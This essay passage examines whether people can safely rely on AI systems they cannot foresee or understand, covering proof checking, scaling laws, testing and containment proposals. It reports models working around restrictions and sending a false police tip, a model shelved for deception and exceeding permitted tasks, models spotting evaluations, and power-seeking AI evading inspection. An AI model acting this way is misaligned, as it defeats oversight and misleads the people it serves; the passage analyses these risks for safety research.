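Chess ratings are a numerical example of this. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and 800 points gives 0.99. The formula uses only the players' ratings, which are calculated from the results of earlier games, and no information about openings or pieces.

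Yampolskiy gives a short proof that exact prediction of a superintelligence is impossible. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would be as intelligent as it is, but by definition nobody is. The proof rules out only predicting all the decisions in time to use them. A person can predict every move of the counter program by slowly working through the search with pencil and paper, and any club player can predict that a grandmaster will recapture after losing a queen. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction is possible. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that even some computationally irreducible systems become predictable if one ignores the small details, much like Wolfram's pockets of reducibility.

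The principle is safest in games, where the rules define every legal move and what counts as a win. In a less familiar field, a more capable agent may know facts that people do not. Yampolskiy uses the term *strong cognitive uncontainability* for cases where people could not recognise an agent's strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. One argument for expecting such cases is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated everything that people in the twentieth could do to them. An observer might still correctly predict that the agent will achieve its goal, but she would first have to know that goal, and she could say little about what else would happen along the way.

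### How anyone knows what a machine is after

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an appeal to a system's goals cannot replace prediction, because knowing that a system has a certain goal already involves predicting what it will tend to do. They are answering the claim that nobody needs to predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as long as everyone knows that the move will bring it closer to winning. They grant that nobody needs to predict every output, since a machine whose outputs people already knew would be pointless.

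Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case depends on what a goal is. A goal might be just a summary of behaviour, as when people say that rabbits want carrots because rabbits tend to eat them. Inferring the behaviour from the goal is then circular. Or the system might acquire its goal in training, in which case nobody can be sure what goal it has acquired. They imagine a robot that has learnt to find a red square in a maze. Given red paint in the real world, it paints the ground red, because it had learnt to value red ground. Finally, engineers might write the goal into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that knowing such a goal would solve the problem, but they call it a technological fantasy for the systems most likely to lead to AGI. Those systems have only a loss function, from which people can predict little about what the finished system will do.

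They concede the case of written search programs. Anyone can read the counter program's goal in the lines that keep the highest and lowest numbers, and reading those lines takes far less work than predicting the program's moves. Deep Blue's designers also knew its goal, because they had programmed it in.

The charge of circularity is weaker than it looks. A farmer who builds a fence after watching rabbits eat carrots all summer is generalising from past cases, and so is anyone who uses a chess rating. Such reasoning can fail when a new case differs from the old ones, and it has failed badly in Go. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit the Go program KataGo. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the new program. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur who worked on the project,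 learnt its trick, which involves slowly surrounding a large group of stones, and won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

People were right about KataGo's goal, because its search uses the real rules for winning and only its judgement of positions comes from training. But they wrongly assumed that it would also play well in positions that ordinary opponents never produce. To apply Vinge's principle, then, a designer needs reason to believe both that the machine has a certain aim and that it will be good at achieving it in the situations it will meet. The designers of a search program can find the aim in the program itself. With a trained language model, they have to infer both from tests, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that this is a form of prediction, though it is much easier than predicting every output. They still think safety can't be proved, because of a further argument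 that no simple procedure can predict with certainty what a deliberating machine will decide. A later section examines that argument along with other theorems.

### How a small program checks a proof that nobody follows

A person who can check each result has less need to know a machine's aims. Finding that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm it with one multiplication, no matter who suggested the factors or why.

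Formal proofs extend this to almost all of mathematics. Each line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. For example, one rule allows the line "B" once the lines "A" and "if A then B" are in place. To apply it, a checker only has to compare symbols, without understanding what A means or why anyone wanted to reach B. If every line passes, the last line is true, provided that the axioms are true and the rules never lead from true lines to a false one. A longer proof takes more time to check but no more insight. In Lean, the language in which most AI systems now write formal proofs, a comparatively small program called the *kernel* does the checking.

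On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without sleep. A day later, the maintainers of Lean's main library of mathematics certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors, the main theorems depended on three standard axioms, and a separately written checker went through the whole proof in under half an hour.

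The checker can itself be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the explanation from Lean's side that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel, which the developers fixed an hour after they received a small example. Lean's release notes (2026) add that an independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but that Kumar had shown how a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different bug in nanoda.

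A second checker therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities also used two checkers that have each been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. People still have to trust something, but unlike the 17 million lines, it is small enough for many people to examine.

Formal checking can also be stricter than human reading. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 126,367 lines of Lean to formalize an important theorem in quantum complexity theory. The work took 63 days and corrected side conditions and intermediate error bounds in the published proof.

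### Reading the theorem instead of the proof

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a certain statement, but people still have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example in code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, since no proof of a false statement would pass. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove would be worse, because the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

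Some statements are so long that such slips are hard to spot. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, the definitions needed just to understand what the theorem says took around 5,600 lines of code. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. OpenAI had released 290 results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

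The clearest case so far comes from physics. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists in four dimensions. Physicists had used the theory successfully for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. According to the announcement, quoted in the physicist Peter Woit's blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the models had finished a written proof on 9 September. The work was so long and complex that OpenAI waited until the Lean version was ready on 16 October.

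Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages and the Lean version to about a million lines. Both build on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s.

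OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists, who said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written version. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee instead checked whether the definitions and the statement in the Lean code matched the standard ones. In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues said the hard part was determining whether the theorem proved was the one announced, rather than whether the proof was valid, "which a computer settles". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first a bit too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

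Woit thinks a gap remains. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he points out that the official problem excludes proofs of "weak existence", which show that a series of approximations has a limit without establishing enough about the limit's properties. He argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. A proof checker can't help here, because the disagreement is about what the prize problem requires.

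The five physicists could rely on a proof they did not understand, but only because they understood its subject well enough to notice that the theorem was too weak. So the third premise of the reconstructed argument, that designers can foresee only what they comprehend, needs another amendment. People can depend on something they do not comprehend if it has been checked and they comprehend what it is supposed to achieve.

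### Truth and understanding in mathematics

Many mathematicians doubt that a checked result was ever their goal. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put in textbooks. AI systems can now solve such problems without this process, and the medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false verdicts could crowd out new ideas.

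In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the objection to become less convincing over time. He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that the classification of finite simple groups was already too long for any one mathematician to absorb fully. Mathematicians may have to work together to interpret what an AI system produces, as they have done with human proofs.

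For some AI proofs this work has barely started, and the checked version does not always help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof, written both as a paper and in Lean, that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. Mathematicians who study the paper are not studying the proof that the computer checked.

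Whether a checked theorem is enough depends on what someone wants to do with it. An engineer who needs to know that a certain calculation always gives the right answer can use the theorem as soon as she understands its statement. To extend it to a case it does not cover, she needs the ideas in the proof. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist whose work OpenAI's models had extended, needed those ideas too. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumed that the new proof was correct because it had a Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it. In machine design, the medallists' complaint is strongest when people want to build the next machine on the ideas in the last one. A checked result may be enough if they only want to use the machine they have.

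### Proofs about AI systems

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to apply the same division of labour to AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) they propose that people write down a requirement, and that a powerful AI system then produces a program and a formal proof that the program meets it. People would need to understand only the requirement and the proof checker. Hardware would run only programs that came with a valid proof. Because it is difficult to prove anything about large neural networks, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using AI to extract what a network has learnt and rewrite it as ordinary code.

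This last step has worked on a very small scale, but nothing comparable exists for a whole language model. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues trained small networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and a program converted the networks for 32 of the tasks into short pieces of Python.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and many others, including Tegmark and Omohundro, generalizes the proposal. It has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which people can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can be probabilistic, showing that the probability of an unacceptable effect is below some small number according to the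 model. The British research agency ARIA put £59 million into a programme on this approach.

For example, the specification for a hospital drug pump might be that the patient never receives more than 5 millilitres in any hour. In the world model, each pulse of the pump delivers 0.1 millilitres and nothing flows between pulses. An AI program decides when to request a pulse, and a simple counter blocks any request that would bring the past hour's total above 50 pulses. Since 50 × 0.1 = 5, the pump meets the specification, even if the AI program is a neural network that nobody can read, because the proof is only about the counter. No general procedure can verify every program, but people writing a program can choose a design that makes the proof easy.

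Suppose the valve wears out and drips between pulses. The patient receives more than 5 millilitres because the world model is no longer true. Or suppose a nurse loads the drug at twice the usual strength. The pump keeps to 5 millilitres and the patient receives a double dose. The proof is still correct, but the specification limited the volume when it should have limited the amount of drug.

The main objection to this approach is that a proof covers only what the specification and the world model state. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal proofs are about symbols, so they can at best guarantee something about a rough approximation of the physical world over a short time. Engineers can describe a valve quite accurately, but nobody has a model that predicts what an arbitrary piece of DNA will do in a human body, so nobody can prove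 that an AI system's designs for DNA are harmless.

One answer is to use many models instead of one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes weighting candidate models by how well they fit the evidence. Before the AI system acts, a guard checks whether any model that is still plausible predicts a high risk of harm. If three plausible models put the risk at 0.1, 0.2 and 30 per cent, the guard uses the 30 per cent estimate and blocks the action. This deals with uncertainty about which candidate is right, but it cannot help if every candidate leaves out the same thing, as would happen if none of the models of the pump included the strength of the drug.

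The specification may be even harder to get right than the world model. Specialists have used standard definitions of Yang–Mills theory for decades, but OpenAI's first formal statement of the theorem was still too weak. Harm has no standard definition, so proving, for example, that a general assistant never helps anyone make a poison would require defining "help" for every question about chemistry, including those from pharmacists and crime novelists, and modeling what each person will do with the answer.

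## The reply that machines can be trained without being understood

Developers train language models without first formally specifying what a good answer is. They collect text, choose a measure of error and use a computer to reduce it. The resulting model can hold a conversation, although none of the developers could have written down how to do so. Some critics of the argument from foresight therefore reply that people can produce intelligence without understanding it.

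Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, make this reply briefly in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that AI researchers owe their recent successes to gradient descent, a procedure that works whether or not anyone understands intelligence. Natural selection also produced human intelligence with no understanding involved. They allow that understanding might help in practice, but deny that it is necessary.

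### One step of gradient descent

Suppose a program estimates how many minutes a pan of water takes to boil. It multiplies the number of litres by a single weight, w, which starts at 2. In the first example, 3 litres took 12 minutes. The program estimates 3 × 2 = 6 minutes, which is 6 too few. If the loss is the square of the error, it is (3w − 12)², which is 36 when w is 2.

To find out which way to move the weight, the program could nudge it and look. At w = 2.01 the loss is about 35.64, so adding 0.01 to the weight takes about 0.36 off the loss. The slope of the loss, also called the *gradient*, is therefore about −36. Calculus gives the exact slope without any nudging. It is 6 × (3w − 12), which comes to −36 when w is 2. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small step size, here 0.01, and subtracts the result from the weight:

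new w = 2 − 0.01 × (−36) = 2.36

The estimate for the same pan rises to 7.08 minutes, and the loss falls to about 24.2. If the program repeats the step, w gets closer and closer to 4, the right answer for this pan. With a step size of 0.2 instead of 0.01, w would jump to 9.2 and the loss would rise to about 243.

The trained spam filter used the same procedure with a different loss. A large network has billions of weights, and nudging each one separately would mean running the network billions of times for a single step. An algorithm called *backpropagation* instead finds all the slopes with one pass forwards through the network and one pass back. Training then adjusts all the weights at once.

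The calculation never uses any information about what a weight is for. A cook who sees the final value of 4 will recognise it as minutes per litre, but the program would have reached 4 even if nobody had recognised it. A large network usually contains nothing so easy to recognise, and the procedure still works.

### The comparison with evolution

In natural selection, organisms vary at random and some leave more descendants than others, with no calculation of which changes would help. Wolfram's random search for long-lived patterns works in much the same way. If such a wasteful process could produce human intelligence, gradient descent might do so with far fewer trials, because it calculates which way to adjust each weight. Landgrebe and Smith's objection that nobody can emulate evolution has little force here, because gradient descent does not emulate it.

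But evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, so its success proves that intelligence can arise without understanding, not that it arises easily. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion, everyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. People therefore cannot tell from their own existence alone how much luck evolution needed.

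The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith notes another difference in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He observes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people will be able to control many aspects of how they build intelligent machines. He leaves open whether this control will be enough, and finds the comparison with evolution "somewhat sobering" in this respect. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but many of the people it produced use contraception.

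Yudkowsky and Soares's reply refutes the inference from "nobody can design such a machine" to "nobody can build one", which is easy to add to the reconstructed argument without noticing. The reply does not affect the argument itself, which concerned only deliberate design.

### Is training a kind of design?

One could object that training still relies on some human understanding. Developers choose the data, the *architecture* (how the network's units connect) and the loss, and they usually have reasons for these choices.

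Developers' choices do make a difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on many combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. They concluded that better data had cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 12 over the period, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, so these factors may be different for the largest models, which can take more than a million times as many.

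The program that carries out gradient descent meets the earlier definition of deliberate design, but the weights do not, since nobody chose them. The data are harder to classify. A developer who adds a million pages of algebra expects the model to get better at algebra, and she is probably right. But she cannot say which weights will change, or whether the model will also get better at planning a delivery route. She is like a dog breeder who picks two calm parents to get calm puppies, and who can partly predict the result although he has not designed the puppies.

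Training is therefore best described as deliberately designing a process that produces a machine nobody designed. This matters for the argument from foresight because developers now have to apply their foresight to the process, where it can be surprisingly good.

### Forecasting the loss before training

In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The loss fell as a *power law* in the amount of computing, the amount of data and the number of weights. Researchers call such regularities *scaling laws*. For computing, the loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the number of operations, used efficiently. Ten times as much computing cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much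 computing.

A developer can fit such a curve to small, cheap models and extend it to a large one. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 and, according to its 2023 technical report, accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve some simple programming problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

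The same technical report describes an ability that did not follow the trend. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and has to answer whether taking it was a good decision. For example, someone might have turned down a bet with excellent odds that would have lost. The right answer depends on the odds, but earlier models tended to answer based on the outcome, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 got almost every question right, although anyone extending that pattern would have expected it to do worse still.

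So a developer may know the loss to within a small margin without knowing what the model will be able to do. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he writes that he does not know what they will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. Some of the code is unpredictable even in principle, so there is a minimum below which the loss cannot fall, but nobody knows what it is.

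The link between loss and ability is weaker still after *reinforcement learning*, the later training by trial and reward that Kaplan credited for o1's lead over GPT-4o. OpenAI's later model o3 has an even larger lead, scoring 149 on the same index with roughly the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that lead to reinforcement learning. A model with a lower loss can even score lower on the index. In Kaplan's figures, as IT之家 reports them, GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902, but scores only 137.

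### The acceleration of 2026

The loss itself has also surprised people. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, examined the figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

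Scaling laws would suggest the opposite. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by the same percentage, so the absolute reductions shrink as the loss falls. If the 2020 exponent applied to OpenAI's code, which is only a rough assumption, reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.878 would take about 1.6 times the computing, and reducing it to 0.744 would take about 45 times.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI caught up on delayed work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026 it finished a model nicknamed Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the new methods with computing power that it had previously been unable to use well. gw does not claim to know this happened,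 but considers it the default explanation unless a better one is found.

The earlier figures fit this account. As thezvi notes, the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so part of the sevenfold difference comes from an unusually slow start. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing and less to AI doing the work, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out.

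None of this contradicts the scaling laws, which predict what a larger training run will achieve with a given recipe. Much of what happened in 2026 seems to have been researchers finding better recipes, and the laws cannot predict when that will happen.

### How long a task can a model complete?

Loss is a poor guide to what a model is useful for. METR measures that more directly with the *time horizon*. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a three-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person three hours, however long the model itself takes.

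The first five figures below are the METR estimates listed in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last is from METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
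| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues used new and harder tasks, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. The models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

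These estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to show where its limit was. Lee also points out that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In an office, people may disagree about what needs doing, and sometimes about whether it was done well.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, has a stronger objection. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he uses data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. He finds that the work is messier than the benchmark tasks, and that the tasks AI can complete are far shorter than those it completes on the benchmarks. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

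If Naam is right, forecasts that extend METR's curve by several years deserve much less trust. But Yudkowsky and Soares's reply does not depend on those forecasts. Between GPT-3.5 and the models of late 2026, the tasks that models could do grew from ones that take a programmer half a minute to ones that take many hours, at least among tidy tasks. Developers achieved this without a theory of intelligence and without being able to read the networks they had trained. The increase would still be very large even if it were reduced heavily to account for the messiness of real work. People have not yet reached the limit on what they can build without understanding it, if there is one.

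### Why this makes the question one of risk

Yudkowsky and Soares intend their reply as a warning, as the title of their book makes clear. If people could build only machines they understood, that limit would also protect them from powerful machines whose aims nobody knew, but training removes the limit.

Carlsmith contrasts powerful AI models with bridges. Engineers make a bridge safe by applying principles they understand, whereas developers find a model by an automatic search and may not understand how it works. An engineer who knows the strength of steel can calculate what a forty-tonne lorry will do to each beam before any lorry crosses. Someone who found the bridge by searching through millions of arrangements of beams and keeping those that held up under cars would not know whether it could also carry the lorry.

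Unlike a bridge, an AI system might also try to prevent an inspection. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with systems that make plans, pursue objectives and understand how power over people would help them. Money, access and freedom from interference would probably help such a system achieve its objectives, whatever they are, so it may have a reason to gain power and keep it. He contrasts these systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread and isn't more intelligent than the people containing it.

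Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe has six steps, from the claim that people will be able to build such systems by 2070 to the claim that humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. The third step depends most on understanding. In it, he claims that developers will find it much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet, than to build systems that do but look attractive enough to use. A search that rewards good results cannot distinguish a system that has the goals its developers intended from one that only behaves that way in the cases they tried. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six steps are true at about 5 per cent, a figure he called highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

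### Two cases from autumn 2026

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, reports that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and everyday work inside the company. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune reported that in July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the incident was discovered only two months later. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

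Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission for. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

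Together, the episodes show that two of the leading developers could not predict how their models would behave and had to find out by watching them. Both episodes were minor compared with anything Carlsmith has in mind, and neither shows that a model was seeking power.

### Can testing make up for missing understanding?

Perhaps developers can learn enough about a machine by observing what it does, without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years, having learnt its effects from the people who took it, before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Bridges are safer partly because engineers have learnt from failures. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a moderate gale in 1940, four months after it opened, because its designers had not understood how wind could make such a light deck twist. Engineers have since tested scale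 models of long bridges in wind tunnels. AI developers can test far more easily than doctors or bridge engineers. They can put a model through thousands of invented situations in a day, train it further where it does badly and test it again, without knowing what any of its weights does.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence for this view, since tests found the fault and the company acted on it. Kaplan has some broader evidence in figures from Anthropic's recent reports, quoted by IT之家. An automatic measure of misaligned behaviour falls as the pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. On this measure at least, the more capable models behave better, although nobody designed their good behaviour part by part.

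Kaplan himself cautions that models have become better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes the falling scores harder to interpret. Aspirin works the same way in a trial as at home, but a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two, in which case a good score would show only how it behaves in tests. Pachocki expects models to become still more aware of evaluation as the loss falls. Further training doesn't necessarily help, because correcting a model whenever it fails a test may teach it to behave well or merely to pass. Kaplan therefore wants tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the companies.

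Some of the unintended actions in Anthropic's report happened during the evaluations, because the models had access to the live internet. To learn how a model behaves in the real world, testers have to give it some contact with the real world or build an imitation that the model cannot tell apart from it. A false tip in a police spam folder does little harm, and Anthropic could correct its procedures afterwards. With a much more capable model, the first serious failure might be irreversible. Testing can make up for a great deal of missing understanding as long as people can survive the failures it uncovers and see enough of them to learn from.

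## Proposals to build general systems from parts people can follow

Some researchers want to build machines whose workings people can follow, or at least whose parts people can watch and limit, instead of relying on tests. They aim to reach general ability by combining such parts. They accept that people's foresight limits what they can deliberately design, and they try to do as much as possible within that limit. Their proposals differ mainly in how much people have to understand and how capable the systems can become.

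### Cognitive emulation

The most demanding proposal is *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from Conjecture, an AI safety company that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022. It calls for systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." Deep Blue would not qualify, because it examined 200 million positions a second, which no grandmaster does.

Conjecture wanted to reproduce the steps of human reasoning rather than the neurons. A step could run as ordinary code or as a neural network, as long as it gave the output that a person's reasoning would give and did nothing unaccounted for in the background. Conjecture used *Magic* to mean computation that works without anyone knowing why, which includes most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Its engineers would use as little Magic as possible and record where and why they used it. Conjecture compared this to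 the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default and requires programmers to mark code as "unsafe" if they want to give up that protection.

Capability would stop at about the human level. Conjecture thought that we know from long experience where human thinking works tolerably well, and that laws and institutions already assume human abilities. It did not think people are especially safe. As a test, it suggested that replacing the people in a system with emulations should not drastically change how the system behaves. The emulations could then help with research on making more powerful systems safe. Conjecture conceded that a malicious or careless user could still do great harm with them.

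Conjecture published few technical details, to avoid helping others who were racing to build more powerful AI. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) later described five phases. Conjecture would first build basic software tools, and then a programming language that mixes ordinary code with requests to a language model. Next it would add many simple skills while keeping the whole system manageable. After that it would teach models harder skills one lesson at a time, checking what they had learnt from each. Finally, it would try to emulate human reasoning. Leahy and Alfour imagined giving the lessons to an "empty" language model that had learnt patterns but no facts, but Conjecture couldn't afford to train one.

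In 2024 the public could try only tools from the first two phases, a platform called Tactics and an early version of the programming language. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit concerned with the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The idea remains largely untested, and the closure alone does not show that it failed.

### Bounded services in place of one agent

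The approach in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) requires people to understand much less about the parts. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected AI to develop into *comprehensive AI services*. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component, and some services develop new ones. The collection is general because it can supply whatever new service people need, so no single agent has to be general.

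Drexler accepts that trained networks are opaque and may remain so. He thinks people can still control them if they know what each service is for and restrict the information and resources that reach it. Suppose a translation service can only receive a text and return a translation, and keeps no memory of either. It cannot book a flight, whatever its network has learned. People would understand each service's behaviour well enough to rely on it, without understanding its mechanism.

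He does not limit these services to human-level skill. A translation service could translate better than any person and know a great deal about the world, because only its task is limited. He also does not think oversight has to slow progress, because people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loop. But he acknowledges that such services would bring ample risks. They could help bad actors, and they could make it easier for someone to build the kind of general agent they were supposed to make unnecessary.

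### Caps on memory and speed

A developer can also limit a machine's resources without understanding its parts. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed limiting an AGI's abilities to those of an average person. Games programmers do something similar when they make a computer-controlled enemy miss its first shot to give the player time to react.

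Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite estimates that the brain stores at most about 10¹⁵ bits and performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would limit the machine's speed to the human maximum and restrict its working memory, since people can keep only about seven items in mind. They would cap long-term storage far below the brain's estimated capacity, because a machine might store knowledge more compactly, and they consider more than 10 gigabytes unsafe. The text of English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes compressed, and they worry that a machine with permanent access to it would have all human knowledge at hand.

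Storage turned out to be a poor guide to ability. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 35 times the cap, although hardly anyone considered it an AGI. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released a few years later in 2024, does much better on exam questions and fits under the cap, at about 5 gigabytes when compressed.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose limiting a machine's software as well as its hardware, because a machine as slow as a person could still reason better than any person or buy more computing power online. They assume that software limits would prevent both. They also suggest copying some human biases. But they argue that fully specifying the limits of human thought is at least as hard as passing an unrestricted Turing test, which means that developers would need something close to a human-level AI before they could describe those limits precisely. Trazzi and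 Yampolskiy therefore offer only rough upper limits.

### Keeping three properties apart

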